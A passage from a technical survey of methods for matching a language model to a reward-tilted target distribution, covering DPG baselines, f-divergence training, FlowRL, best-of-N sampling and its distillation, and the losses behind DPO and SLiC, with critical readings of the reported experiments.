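As the proposal improves, passing responses become more common and their weights shrink. In the four-response example where C and D pass, the original proposal has 80 per cent of its draws rejected, and the rest get a weight of 5. If 80 per cent of the draws pass instead, the average weight of a passing response drops to 1.25. In their ablation study, the adaptive proposal sped up convergence. Exact rejection sampling from a fixed reference model has no comparable way to use earlier draws to improve later ones.

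### Reinforcement learning as reverse KL

Reinforcement learning draws responses from the model being trained. The basic policy gradient method, REINFORCE, weights each response by its reward. With a KL penalty, the weight becomes

r(x,y) − β log [ π_θ(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) ]

This weight depends on the model's parameters, so differentiating its mean adds a term, but *On Reinforcement Learning and Distribution Matching for Fine-Tuning Language Models* (Korbak, Dymetman and colleagues, 2022) shows that this term is zero. The term is proportional to the average of ∇ log π_θ over the model's own responses, which equals the gradient of the sum of all response probabilities. That sum is always 1, so its gradient is zero.

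The usual policy gradient is therefore the correct gradient of the penalised objective J. Following it raises J and so lowers the reverse KL, KL(π_θ, π*). Reinforcement learning from human feedback usually applies this gradient through proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which limits how far each update can move the model.

DPG is not a form of reward maximisation, a possibility Korbak and colleagues also consider because the ratio π*/π_θ appears in its gradient where a reward would. The mean of that ratio over the model's own responses is 1 whatever the parameters, so training cannot increase it.

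Estimates of both gradients are noisy when the batch is small. Reinforcement learning reduces the noise by subtracting a constant B, called a baseline, from every weight. This leaves the average gradient unchanged, for the same reason that the extra term vanishes, but individual estimates can vary much less. The usual choice for B is the mean reward, which changes as the model changes. In DPG, the corresponding baseline is Z, the mean of the unnormalised weight. Z stays constant during training, so a developer can average estimates of it from the entire run.

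The baseline's effect is clearest when the model already matches the target, because every normalised weight is then 1. Without a baseline, each response still updates the parameters, and the updates cancel only on average. Subtracting 1 from the weights makes every update zero. The baseline also lets the model learn from failed responses. In plain DPG, a response that fails a hard test has a weight of 0 and contributes nothing. With the baseline, its weight is −1, which directly lowers its probability.

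### Experiments with GPT-2

Korbak and colleagues tested the baseline on GPT-2 small (117 million parameters), generating texts of 40 tokens. Six of their ten tasks required every text to pass a test, such as containing the word "amazing", containing a word from a list about science, or expressing positive sentiment according to a classifier. The other four set requirements on the whole distribution, for example that half of all biographies mention a woman. They compared adaptive DPG with and without the baseline on all ten tasks, and also compared it with plain REINFORCE and with PPO with a KL penalty on the six pass/fail tasks.

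REINFORCE passed every test every time, but its models ended up 65 to 117 nats away from the original GPT-2, and most produced highly repetitive text. The table shows results for the other methods on three tasks.

| Task | Method | Share of texts that pass | KL(target, model) | KL(model, reference) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Amazing" | PPO with KL penalty | 0.82 | 4.56 | 5.88 |
| | DPG | 0.65 | 2.57 | 5.06 |
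| | DPG with baseline | 0.69 | 2.10 | 4.74 |
| Science words | PPO with KL penalty | 1.00 | 6.10 | 5.88 |
| | DPG | 0.52 | 2.27 | 2.89 |
| | DPG with baseline | 0.54 | 1.78 | 2.11 |
| Positive sentiment | PPO with KL penalty | 0.98 | 5.70 | 5.98 |
| | DPG | 0.59 | 1.68 | 1.89 |
| | DPG with baseline | 0.60 | 1.67 | 1.88 |

For a hard target, the forward KL is the negative logarithm of the model's pass rate plus the divergence between the target and the model's passing responses. On the science task, DPG with a baseline fails 46 per cent of the time, which adds 0.62 nats, and its passing texts have the wrong proportions, which adds another 1.16. PPO always writes about science, so its first term is zero, but its texts are 6.1 nats from the target, which means they resemble the original GPT-2's science texts much less than DPG's do.

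The methods also had different targets, so this isn't a clean comparison of forward and reverse KL. The PPO runs were set to aim for a divergence of 6 nats from the reference model. GPT-2 passes the science test 6 per cent of the time without being trained to, so a model can pass every time with a divergence of only 2.8 nats, and the extra 3 nats add no reward. A stronger penalty might well have brought PPO closer to the target.

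The evidence for the baseline is better, because the methods with and without it are otherwise identical. Adding the baseline brought the model closer to the reference in all ten tasks and increased the share of texts meeting the requirement in seven. Korbak and colleagues say that it also reduced the forward KL in all ten, but their figures show a reduction in only nine. On a task combining sports with female pronouns, the forward KL rose from 0.24 to 0.87. Some of the gains are tiny, such as the one for positive sentiment, and the figures have no error bars.

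Some of the divergence estimates are also doubtful. For the word "WikiLeaks", the reported forward KL for PPO is 0.00 with a pass rate of 68 per cent, which can't be right because the failures alone imply at least 0.39 nats. The estimates come from importance sampling, which can miss the responses that contribute most to the divergence.

Batch size made a larger difference. DPG with a baseline needed one million samples before half of its texts contained "amazing" when it used batches of 256 texts, and four million when it used batches of 2,048. Without the baseline, the runs with batches of 256 never reached that level. In a separate test on two tasks with three random seeds each, the baseline lowered the variance of the gradient estimates, as the theory predicts.

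### One gradient for many divergences

Forward and reverse KL are two members of a larger family. An f-divergence applies a convex function f, with f(1) = 0, to the ratio of two probabilities and averages the result:

D_f(π_θ, π*) = E_{y~π*}[ f( π_θ(y|x) / π*(y|x) ) ]

Choosing f(t) = −log t gives the forward KL, and f(t) = t log t gives the reverse KL. (When the target rules out some responses, the definition needs an extra term for the probability that the model gives them.) Go and colleagues prove that one formula gives the gradient for the whole family:

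∇ D_f(π_θ, π*) = E_{y~π_θ}[ f′( π_θ(y|x) / π*(y|x) ) ∇ log π_θ(y|x) ]

f-DPG draws responses from the current model and weights each by −f′, where f is the function that defines the divergence. This weight takes the place of a reward. Setting f(t) = −log t recovers DPG, and setting f(t) = t log t recovers reinforcement learning with a KL penalty. The paper also adds total variation and the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which compares the model and target distributions with their average.

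The narrow and broad models from earlier show how the weights differ. The weights below include constants that don't affect the average gradient, chosen so that a perfect match gives a weight of zero for both KL divergences and Jensen–Shannon.

| Model | Response | Target ÷ model | Forward KL | Reverse KL | Jensen–Shannon | Total variation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow | Good answer 1 | 0.5 | −0.5 | −0.69 | −0.29 | −0.5 |
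| Narrow | Good answer 2 | 49 | +48 | +3.89 | +3.22 | +0.5 |
| Narrow | Bad answer | 2 | +1 | +0.69 | +0.41 | +0.5 |
| Broad | Either good answer | 1.63 | +0.63 | +0.49 | +0.28 | +0.5 |
| Broad | Bad answer | 0.05 | −0.95 | −3.00 | −0.64 | −0.5 |

Under forward KL, the neglected second answer gets a weight of +48, but the narrow model samples it only once in a hundred responses. Most batches of a few dozen responses therefore miss it, and a batch that contains it produces a large update. Reverse KL weights the neglected answer less heavily and the broad model's bad answer more heavily. Jensen–Shannon avoids both extremes. Total variation never gives a large weight, but its weight switches between −0.5 and +0.5 however small the mismatch, so its gradient stays noisy even near the target.

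Go and colleagues compared the four divergences on thirteen tasks, mostly with GPT-2 small. In one task, the reward was the logarithm of a classifier's probability that a text is positive, with β = 0.1. The target then multiplies each text's original probability by the classifier's probability to the tenth power, so a text rated 50 per cent likely to be positive gets about a thousandth of the weight of one rated 100 per cent likely. Training on reverse KL produced the most positive texts and the lowest reverse KL, but it did not reduce the other three divergences, and its output was the least varied. The other objectives reduced all four divergences, and Jensen–Shannon did best overall.

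On tasks that required a particular word, training on forward KL ended with a higher forward KL than training on any of the alternatives, even though forward KL was the quantity being minimized. The rarest of these words was "Wikileaks", which appeared in 8 texts per million. The likely explanation is noise from rare, heavily weighted samples, though larger batches reduced the noise without closing the gap. Forward KL still lagged when the target was one that a network of the same architecture could match exactly, so the problem wasn't simply that the model couldn't represent the target. Reverse KL lost variety early in that experiment and later recovered it.

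Training a model to match a distribution can go wrong in two ways. Among imperfect models, the objective may rank the wrong one highest, or it may rank the right one highest but give gradients too noisy to find it. The forward KL's reputation for preserving variety concerns only the first problem.

When the task was to raise the average "regard" score of texts about Muslims to that of texts about Christians, the reference model started close to the target and total variation did worst. The ratio of the two scores rose from 0.68 to 0.80 on average across the four methods. Jensen–Shannon also beat forward KL on a summarisation task that required each summary to name at least four people, places or other entities, all of them present in the source article.

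Go and colleagues recommend Jensen–Shannon divergence as a default because in every experiment where they plotted reward against variety, no other objective beat it on both. The objectives ranked in the same order from 117 million to 1.5 billion parameters, but these are small models with short outputs, and most of the requirements were simple. Kruszewski and colleagues' 2025 work on Lean proofs extends the approach to reasoning models, using a family of divergences that runs from forward to reverse KL.

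### Trajectory balance and FlowRL

Generative flow networks, or GFlowNets, reach distribution matching from another direction. Researchers first developed them to build objects such as molecules step by step, so that the probability of each finished object is proportional to its reward. One of their training objectives, trajectory balance, applies directly to language models. In the notation used here, the loss for one response is

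( log Z_φ(x) + log π_θ(y|x) − log π_ref(y|x) − r(x,y)/β )²

A small network, Z_φ, learns to estimate the normalising constant for each prompt. The loss is zero for every response only if π_θ equals π* and Z_φ equals Z.

*FlowRL* (Zhu, Cheng et al., 2025) shows that for responses drawn from the current model, the expected gradient of this loss with respect to θ matches that of the reverse KL up to a constant factor. The gradient of the squared error is twice the bracket times ∇ log π_θ, and the bracket equals log Z_φ minus the penalised reward divided by β. So on fresh samples, trajectory balance is reinforcement learning with a KL penalty and log Z_φ as a learned baseline. The two methods differ on samples from other sources, because the trajectory balance loss still has its minimum at π* as long as those samples cover every response.

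FlowRL adapts trajectory balance to reasoning models whose responses can run to 8,000 tokens. The log-probability of a response is a sum over its tokens, so long responses can produce very large gradients. Zhu and colleagues therefore divide the log-probabilities by response length. They also rescale the rewards within each group of eight responses to have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, then multiply them by 15. They use a clipped importance weight to correct for samples from slightly outdated versions of the model.

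These changes move the method a long way from π*. With the length correction, the loss is zero when

log [ π_θ(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) ] = |y| × ( 15 r̂ − log Z_φ(x) )

where |y| is the number of tokens and r̂ is the rescaled reward. Suppose two responses of 1,000 tokens differ by one standard deviation in reward. The loss then calls for multiplying the odds of the better one by exp(15,000). Put differently, the penalty can offset one standard deviation of reward only if the model's log-probabilities shift by an average of 15 nats per token. In practice, the penalty is so weak that the training resembles reward maximisation. Rescaling the rewards also makes the target move, because r̂ depends on how well the current model does.

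Zhu and colleagues trained two Qwen2.5 base models, with 7 and 32 billion parameters, on mathematics problems. They compared FlowRL with PPO, REINFORCE++ (a refinement of REINFORCE) and GRPO, which compares each response with others to the same prompt. The table shows accuracy in per cent, averaged over six benchmarks and 16 responses per problem.

| | 32 billion parameters | 7 billion parameters |
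|---|---|---|
| Before training | 22.7 | 23.0 |
| REINFORCE++ | 27.1 | 31.5 |
| GRPO | 38.3 | 32.5 |
| PPO | 43.3 | 32.0 |
| FlowRL | 48.4 | 35.6 |

The paper's headline gains of 10.0 per cent over GRPO and 5.1 per cent over PPO are in percentage points and apply to the larger model. The smaller model's gains are 3.2 and 3.7 points. On AMC 2023, a set of competition problems, the smaller model scored 54.5 per cent with FlowRL and between 63 and 67 per cent with the three other methods. The larger model also scored higher on AMC 2023 with PPO and GRPO than with FlowRL. On all three programming benchmarks, FlowRL had the best results for a 7-billion-parameter model that DeepSeek had already trained to reason.

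Zhu and colleagues attribute the gains to more varied solutions. GPT-4o-mini, acting as a judge, gave FlowRL's answers to competition problems nearly twice the diversity score of PPO's. On the programming benchmark LiveCodeBench, however, going from the average single attempt to the best of 16 adds 18.8 points with FlowRL, 19.4 with PPO and 19.6 with GRPO. If the variety helped to solve more problems, extra attempts should add more with FlowRL than with PPO. FlowRL's advantage on this benchmark comes from a higher success rate per attempt.

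An ablation suggests that the results depend heavily on implementation. Without the clipped importance weight, the smaller model's average score in mathematics fell from 35.6 to 26.7 per cent, below all three competing methods. That drop is more than twice FlowRL's lead over any of them. The results are good evidence that this training method works on these models, but only weak evidence that it works because it matches a reward distribution.

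## Best-of-N, and models trained to imitate it

Best-of-N, which returns the highest-scoring of N draws, needs only a reward model that can rank responses, not β or r_max. Its output distribution can be close to π* but does not match it exactly. Because best-of-N requires N draws for every answer, several groups have trained models to produce the best-of-N distribution in a single draw.

### The distribution of the best of N

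Assume no two responses have the same reward. Let F(y) be the quantile of response y, meaning the probability that a response drawn from the reference model scores no higher than y. In the four-response example, the quantiles of A, B, C and D are 0.5, 0.8, 0.95 and 1.

The best of N draws scores no higher than y only if all N of them score no higher than y, which has probability F(y)^N. Subtracting the probability that all N score strictly lower leaves the probability that y itself is the best:

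π_N(y|x) = F(y)^N − ( F(y) − π_ref(y|x) )^N

Best-of-4 therefore returns C with probability 0.95⁴ − 0.8⁴, or 0.405. When each response is very unlikely, as long texts usually are, the formula simplifies to

π_N(y|x) ≈ π_ref(y|x) × N F(y)^(N−1)

The win rate and the KL divergence both follow from this. Against one more draw from the reference model, best-of-N wins with probability N/(N+1), because each of the N + 1 draws is equally likely to be the best. The KL divergence from the reference model is the average of log[N F^(N−1)] over the returned responses. The average of log F is −1/N, so the KL is log N − (N−1)/N. Best-of-10 wins 91 per cent of the time at a KL of 1.40 nats.

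*Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) proves that the KL formula is only an upper bound, though many papers have used it as if it were exact. It also proves that N/(N+1) is an upper bound on the win rate. The table gives the exact values for the four-response example, counting a tie as half a win.

| N | Mean reward | Highest mean reward at the same KL | KL (nats) | log N − (N−1)/N | Win rate | N/(N+1) |
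|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.21 | 1.25 | 0.14 | 0.19 | 64% | 67% |
| 4 | 1.71 | 1.80 | 0.57 | 0.64 | 78% | 80% |
| 16 | 2.53 | 2.57 | 1.70 | 1.84 | 92% | 94% |
| 64 | 2.96 | 2.96 | 2.79 | 3.17 | 97% | 98% |

The target at β = 1 has a mean reward of 1.76 and a KL of 0.53, which is a higher reward and a lower KL than best-of-4.

The KL formula fails when the same response is likely to appear more than once among the N draws. If no response has a probability above δ, the formula overstates the KL by at most 2N(N−1)δ. Once N is well above 1/p, where p is the probability of the best response, that response is almost certainly among the draws already, so extra draws barely change the output. The true KL then stops growing while the formula's value keeps rising. With 1,024 draws in the example, the true KL is 3.00 nats and the formula gives 5.93.

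This problem occurs at ordinary values of N for short factual answers. Beirami and colleagues tested Gemma 9B on prompts such as "What is the capital of France?" and found the formula loose even at N of about 20. Published plots of reward against KL that rely on the formula therefore overstate the KL of best-of-N and make it look worse than it is. A simple correction averages log[ (1 − (1−ε)^N) / ε ] over many runs, where ε is the reference model's probability of the response that best-of-N returned. This is also an upper bound, but it levels off as the true KL does. At N = 1,024 in the example, it gives the correct value of 3.00.

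### How it differs from rejection sampling

Unlike statistical rejection sampling, best-of-N always returns an answer after N draws, and it uses only the order of the rewards. If D's reward rose from 3 to 30, best-of-4 would still return D 19 per cent of the time, while π* at β = 1 would return D almost every time. Ignoring the scale is convenient because a reward model's scale is largely arbitrary, but it discards any real information about how much better one response is than another.

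Like any rule that selects from N draws, best-of-N can multiply a response's probability by at most N. It comes close to this limit only for rare responses near the top of the ranking, such as D, whose probability grows by a factor of 3.7 under best-of-4. There is no similar limit on how far a probability can fall, and the worst response goes from probability p to p^N. A makes up half of the reference model's output, but best-of-16 returns it only about once in 65,000 times. The target with the same KL returns it 1.4 per cent of the time.

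When the verifier returns only 0 or 1, best-of-N is nearly the same as rejection sampling that gives up after N draws. Best-of-N returns a passing response with probability 1 − (1−p)^N, where p is the pass rate. With a pass rate of 0.2, ten draws give a passing response 89 per cent of the time. If it breaks ties at random, its passing responses follow the hard target exactly.

With a graded reward, a developer can set a threshold and draw responses until one reaches it. Beirami and colleagues call this rewind-and-repeat and compare it with best-of-N. If a fraction w of the original model's responses reach the threshold, the method takes 1/w draws on average, and its output distribution has a KL divergence of log(1/w) from the original model's. The response it returns beats a single draw from the original model with probability 1 − w/2.

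| | Average draws | Win rate | KL (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-10 | 10 | 91% | 1.40 |
| Threshold at the top 10% | 10 | 95% | 2.30 |
| Threshold at the top 24.6% | 4.1 | 88% | 1.40 |

Best-of-N wins more often than sampling with a reward threshold when the two are compared at the same divergence from the reference model, but the order reverses when they are compared at the same number of draws. The threshold is harder to use because a reward that puts a response in the top tenth for one prompt may be unattainable for another.

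Developers can also apply best-of-N to parts of a response. Blockwise best-of-N, which Mudgal and colleagues introduced, draws N candidates for the next block of tokens, keeps the best, and continues from there. Beirami and colleagues say that it generally reaches similar trade-offs between reward and KL with an N ten times smaller. To see why, suppose the reward is the number of heads in 100 coin tosses. Tossing twice at every step and keeping the better result takes 200 tosses and gives 75 heads on average. Only about one in 3.5 million whole sequences of 100 fair tosses contains 75 or more heads. With text, however, the method needs a way to score unfinished responses, and a block that scores well may still lead to a poor response.

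### How close it comes to the target

The best-of-N distribution has the same exponential form as π*, but with a different reward. Sessa, Dadashi and colleagues (2024) note in *BOND* that the factor F^(N−1) equals exp[(N−1) log F]. When individual responses are very unlikely, best-of-N is therefore the optimum of the KL-penalised objective with reward log F(y) and β = 1/(N−1).

The value of log F rises fastest at the bottom of the ranking. Moving a response from the 1st percentile to the 2nd adds as much to log F as moving it from the 50th to the 100th. Best-of-N is therefore better at avoiding bad responses than at selecting excellent ones over good ones.

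For the original reward, best-of-N matches π* exactly only if log F is a straight line in r. Balasundaram and Rameshwar (2026), in *The Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment with Memory*, prove that this requires a highest possible reward, and that the amount by which responses fall short of it must follow an exponential distribution with mean β(N−1). In that case M is exactly N, so exact rejection sampling would also take N draws on average. The match is exact only when rewards are continuous. In a discrete version with d equally likely responses, the KL between the two distributions shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/d².

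In the more typical case of normally distributed rewards, the target raises the mean reward by σ²/β, where σ is the standard deviation of the reward under the reference model. Best-of-N raises it by σ times the expected maximum of N standard normal draws, which is 1.54 for N = 10 and 2.51 for N = 100. The target and best-of-N have the same mean reward when β equals σ divided by that expected maximum.

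| N | Matching β | KL of best-of-N | KL of the target | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.65σ | 1.40 | 1.18 | 0.22 |
| 100 | 0.40σ | 3.62 | 3.14 | 0.47 |
| 10,000 | 0.26σ | 8.21 | 7.42 | 0.79 |

β falls slowly as N grows. *Sample, Don't Search* (2025) derives a similar approximation under what it calls strong assumptions, with β shrinking at roughly the rate of σ/√(2 log N). Because the mean rewards are equal, the last column is also the KL divergence of best-of-N from the target. It grows with N in absolute terms, but falls from 16 to 10 per cent of best-of-N's total KL.

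*Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment* (Yang, Salamatian and colleagues, 2024) proves a result of this kind for long responses. The proof assumes that the reference model draws each of m tokens independently and that the reward is a sum over tokens. The target may diverge from the reference model by δ nats per token, and N is exp(mδ). As m grows, the KL divergence between best-of-N and the target, divided by m, goes to zero.

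The paper concludes that the two distributions must be close in KL. The theorem is weaker, since it also allows the total divergence to grow, as long as it grows more slowly than the response length. The required N is also enormous. At a tenth of a nat per token, a 200-token response would need 485 million draws. The paper's numerical checks give more support to its conclusion in small cases. With randomly generated models and rewards over more than 1,000 possible outputs, the KL stayed below 0.01 for every N up to 1,000. With fewer than ten possible outputs, it stayed below 0.5.

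Real language models don't choose tokens independently. Balasundaram and Rameshwar extend the theorem to models in which each token depends on a fixed number of earlier ones. The extension still requires the reward to be a sum of local scores, which suits a penalty for repetition but not a judgement of whether an argument is coherent.

Best-of-N has a stronger justification when the goal is win rate, meaning how often the new answer beats the old one. *BoNBoN Alignment for Large Language Models and the Sweetness of Best-of-n Sampling* (2024) argues that best-of-N is essentially optimal in its trade-off between win rate and KL. For example, best-of-10 has a KL of 1.40 nats and a win rate of 90.91 per cent, while the highest win rate possible at that KL is 90.95 per cent. A developer who cares only about win rate therefore gains almost nothing by replacing best-of-N with the optimal distribution.

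### Soft best-of-N

Increasing N doesn't bring best-of-N closer to π* at a fixed β. Beyond some point it takes best-of-N past the target and towards the single highest-scoring response. *Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* (2025) fixes this by changing the last step. After drawing N responses, it picks one at random, choosing response i with probability

exp(r_i/β) / Σ_j exp(r_j/β)

A very small β gives ordinary best-of-N, and a very large β gives a plain draw from the reference model. For any β in between, the output converges to π* as N grows. The paper bounds the remaining error by

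KL(π*, soft best-of-N) ≤ log( 1 + V/N )

where V is the variance of exp(r/β) under the reference model divided by its squared mean. It also proves that no bound can shrink faster than 1/N in general.

In the four-response example at β = 1, V is 1.64. The comparison with ordinary best-of-N depends on N:

| | A | B | C | D | Mean reward | KL from π* to it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target | 0.146 | 0.238 | 0.323 | 0.293 | 1.76 | 0 |
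| Best-of-4 | 0.063 | 0.347 | 0.405 | 0.185 | 1.71 | 0.09 |
| Soft best-of-4 | 0.251 | 0.323 | 0.287 | 0.139 | 1.31 | 0.10 |
| Best-of-16 | 0.00002 | 0.028 | 0.412 | 0.560 | 2.53 | 1.58 |

With four draws, the soft version is no closer to the target than ordinary best-of-N, and its mean reward is much lower. With more draws, it gets closer to the target than ordinary best-of-N does. At N = 16, its divergence from the target is at most 0.10, compared with 1.58 for ordinary best-of-N.

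Convergence is slow when β is small. Drawing 100 samples guarantees a divergence of at most 0.1 nats when rewards lie between 0 and 1 and β is at least 0.27. If β is half that value, the same guarantee requires 4,200 samples.

The paper also shows that, when no reward is negative, the mean reward of soft best-of-N falls short of the target's by at most a fraction (M−1)/(M−1+N), where M is the largest ratio of target to reference probability. In the example, guaranteeing a shortfall of at most 5 per cent takes 93 draws, while exact rejection sampling needs 5.9 on average and has no error. Soft best-of-N is therefore a poor choice when the highest reward is known, but it works without that knowledge and always finishes after N draws.

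### Training a model to give the best of N in one draw

The simplest way to imitate best-of-N is to run it on many prompts and fine-tune the model on the winning outputs, as RAFT does. This minimises the forward KL to the best-of-N distribution. Amini, Vieira and colleagues (2024) tried this with GPT-2 in *Variational Best-of-N Alignment* and found that the fine-tuning could not combine high reward with low divergence from the reference model. Three methods published in mid-2024 use more information from the samples than just which one won.

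BOND, short for best-of-N distillation, comes from Google DeepMind. It minimises the Jeffreys divergence, a weighted average of forward and reverse KL:

(1 − w) KL(π_N, π_θ) + w KL(π_θ, π_N)

The forward part is ordinary fine-tuning on the best-of-N winners. The reverse part is reinforcement learning with log F as the reward and β = 1/(N−1). To estimate F for a response, BOND draws several responses from the reference model and takes the fraction that score no higher.

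A large N makes training harder because each example for the forward part requires N draws, and raising F to the power N−1 magnifies any error in the estimate of F. Sessa and colleagues avoid both problems by working in small steps. The best of two draws from a best-of-2 model has the same distribution as the best of four draws from the original. A model that perfectly learns the best-of-2 distribution of its own latest version, ten times in a row, therefore reaches best-of-1,024 without comparing more than two draws at once.

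The practical version, J-BOND, keeps a second copy of the model, called the anchor, which starts as the reference model. For each prompt it does the following:

1. Draw two responses from the anchor and one from the model in training.
2. Increase the model's probability of the better anchor response.
3. Give the model's own response a reward of −log 16 if it scores below both anchor responses and 0 otherwise, then apply a policy gradient with a KL penalty towards the anchor.
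4. Move the anchor's parameters a small way towards the model's.

The value −log 16 makes the rough reward correct on average for a response at the anchor's median. Such a response scores below both anchor draws a quarter of the time, so its average rough reward is a quarter of −log 16, or −log 2, the logarithm of its quantile (1/2).

Sessa and colleagues first tested BOND on news summarisation with T5, using a reward model that checks whether the source supports the summary. With N = 8, the Jeffreys objective with equal weights reduced both the forward and reverse KL divergences. It raised the reward quantile about as much as reverse KL alone did, and more than forward KL alone. Runs with N fixed at 4, 8 or 16 levelled off, starting with the smallest N. The iterated version kept improving, with essentially the same trade-off between reward and KL.

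On Gemma 7B, J-BOND achieved higher reward at a given KL than REINFORCE did at any of four penalty strengths from 0.001 to 1. This comparison didn't include best-of-N sampling, so it doesn't measure how much of best-of-N's gain the trained model kept. Google used J-BOND to train Gemma 1.1, RecurrentGemma and CodeGemma 1.1.

J-BOND doesn't require developers to choose a penalty strength in advance, which the paper presents as an advantage. But the anchor keeps moving, so training has no fixed target short of the highest-scoring responses, and the developer still has to decide how far to go by choosing when to stop. Stopping late risks overoptimisation, where the reward model's score rises while true quality falls.

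Variational best-of-N, from Amini and colleagues at ETH Zürich, uses the reverse KL alone. A lower bound on its objective has a familiar form:

(N − 1) E_{y~π_θ}[ log F(y) ] − KL(π_θ, π_ref)

N is only a coefficient here, so training towards best-of-100 takes no more samples than training towards best-of-10. The extra work is estimating F before training starts. Across 5,000 prompts for film reviews, estimates from 250 draws per prompt were statistically indistinguishable from those from 600. With N = 10, even 32 draws per prompt gave competitive results, and preparing the draws took ten minutes on one A100 GPU.

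Those checks provide little information about the top of the ranking, which matters most when N is large. With 200 reference draws, one can't reliably rank responses within the top 0.5 per cent, where 39 per cent of best-of-100's answers lie. Amini and colleagues used N = 100 and 200 draws in their summarisation experiment, and fitted a smooth exponential curve to the estimates. The reward at the top therefore depended as much on the shape of that curve as on data.

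BoNBoN trains on the best and the worst of each batch of N, so it also uses a response that best-of-N would throw away. Under the best-of-N distribution, the quantity log(π_N/π_ref) is higher for the best draw than for the worst by an average of

(N − 1) × ( 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/(N−1) )

which is about 18 nats for N = 8. One part of the loss pushes the model's log ratios towards this gap, and the other is ordinary fine-tuning on the best response. All the samples come from the reference model, so the method doesn't need to generate text during training.

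Amini and colleagues compared these methods on a GPT-2 model that writes film reviews, with a sentiment classifier as the reward model. They varied each method's optimisation strength and collected the results that no other trained model beat on both reward and KL. The table shows each method's share of these results. Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains on pairs of responses without a separate reward model.

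| | Share when scored by win rate | Share when scored by mean reward |
|---|---|---|
| Variational best-of-N | 50% | 50% |
| DPO | 42% | 10% |
| PPO with KL penalty | 4% | 33% |
| BoNBoN | 4% | 7% |

Best-of-N sampling itself did better than all four. BoNBoN's poor result comes from a rival group's implementation, so it is weaker evidence than an independent comparison would be.

The second experiment trained a 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model to summarise Reddit posts, and a larger reward model that was not used in training scored the summaries. Variational best-of-N came closest to best-of-N. It clearly beat PPO at sampling temperatures of 0.25 and 0.5, which favour each model's most likely tokens, and roughly matched it at 0.75 and 1. Sampling temperature is separate from β. Training fits the model's distribution at a sampling temperature of 1, so the advantage appears only when the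 model is sampled away from the distribution it learned.

Amini and colleagues show one post with a summary from each method. The reference model's summary scores 3.08, PPO's 4.59, variational best-of-N's 6.79 and best-of-N's 9.18. Variational best-of-N therefore achieved 61 per cent of best-of-N's gain over the reference model, and PPO achieved 25 per cent. These percentages may not hold in general, since they come from a single post with summaries sampled at a temperature of 0.5, but the methods rank in the same order on average.

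All of these experiments used models released before 2025, and most of the models were small even then. The results support the claim that imitation captures part of best-of-N's advantage, but they don't show how large that part would be for current models. Imitation also ties the model to one version of the reward. *Evaluation of Best-of-N Sampling Strategies for Language Model Alignment* (2025) points out that when preferences change, best-of-N needs only a new reward model, whereas a trained model has to be retrained.

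### Training for best-of-N at use

A developer who plans to run best-of-N on the finished model needs only the best of the N draws to be good, not every draw.

Suppose a model can use two approaches to a class of problems. The first solves 55 per cent of them and the second the other 45 per cent, but the model can't predict which one will work. Training for single attempts teaches it to use the first approach every time, so all eight draws of best-of-8 fail on 45 per cent of the problems. A model that picks either approach at random with equal probability solves only half of the problems in one attempt, but at least one of its eight draws succeeds more than 99 per cent of the time.

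Suppose one draw succeeds with probability p. With a verifier, a small increase in p raises the chance of at least one success in N draws by N(1−p)^(N−1) times that increase. For N = 8, this multiplier is 5.6 when p is 5 per cent and 0.06 when p is 50 per cent. Training for best-of-N therefore shifts effort towards problems the model rarely solves.

Chow, Tennenholtz and colleagues (2024) developed imitation-learning and reinforcement-learning methods for this objective in *Inference-Aware Fine-Tuning for Best-of-N Sampling in Large Language Models*. The main obstacle is that choosing the highest-scoring response isn't differentiable, so ordinary gradient methods don't work on it. Chow and colleagues report better performance under best-of-N and find that the trained models mix their best responses with more varied ones that might suit a particular prompt better.

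*InfAlign* (2024) reaches the same goal by changing the reward rather than the training algorithm. It replaces each reward with its quantile under the reference model, applies a transformation chosen for the inference-time procedure, and then trains with ordinary KL-penalised reinforcement learning. When individual responses are very unlikely, the quantiles are uniformly distributed whatever the reward model, so one transformation can work for every prompt and reward model as long as the inference-time procedure stays the same. If there is no such procedure, the untransformed quantile is the right reward for maximising win rate.

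*A Survey of Frontiers in LLM Reasoning* (2025) groups BOND with these two methods as inference-aware training, but BOND has nearly the opposite purpose, since it aims to make best-of-N unnecessary at inference time. In principle, BOND and best-of-N can still be combined. Running best-of-4 on a perfect imitator of best-of-16 is exactly equivalent to best-of-64. An imperfect imitator that has lost some of the rarer good answers gains less, because its four samples will often be the same answer.

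## Statistical Rejection Sampling Optimization

Statistical Rejection Sampling Optimization (RSO) trains a language model on pairs of responses, one preferred to the other, and uses rejection sampling to choose which responses go into the pairs. Tianqi Liu, Yao Zhao and colleagues at Google introduced it in 2023 in *Statistical Rejection Sampling Improves Preference Optimization*.

### The losses of DPO and SLiC

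RSO takes its loss functions from two earlier methods. Direct preference optimization (DPO) starts from the formula for π* and solves it for the reward:

r(x,y) = β log[ π*(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) ] + β log Z(x)

It then assumes the Bradley–Terry model of preferences, in which people prefer y₁ to y₂ with probability σ(r(x,y₁) − r(x,y₂)), where σ(t) = 1/(1 + exp(−t)). A lead of one point means a 73 per cent chance of winning the comparison, and a lead of three points means 95 per cent. Only the difference in reward matters, so log Z(x) cancels. DPO puts the model in training, π_θ, in place of π* and maximises the likelihood of the observed preferences:

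L = −E[ log σ( β log[ π_θ(y_w|x) / π_ref(y_w|x) ] − β log[ π_θ(y_l|x) / π_ref(y_l|x) ] ) ]

Here y_w is the winner of a comparison and y_l is the loser. This is logistic regression with β log(π_θ/π_ref) as the score of a response. The gradient from each pair pushes the winner's log-probability up and the loser's down, in proportion to the probability the model still assigns to the wrong label. Training does not require generating new text.

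*Statistical Learning Theory for Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) points out that the loss compares the responses' probabilities relative to the reference model, not their raw probabilities. If the reference model gives the winner a probability of 0.01 and the loser 0.06, a trained model that gives them 0.02 and 0.03 ranks the pair correctly by this measure, although it still produces the loser more often.

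SLiC, short for sequence likelihood calibration, uses a hinge loss instead:

L = max( 0, δ − log π_θ(y_w|x) + log π_θ(y_l|x) ) − λ log π_θ(y_sup|x)

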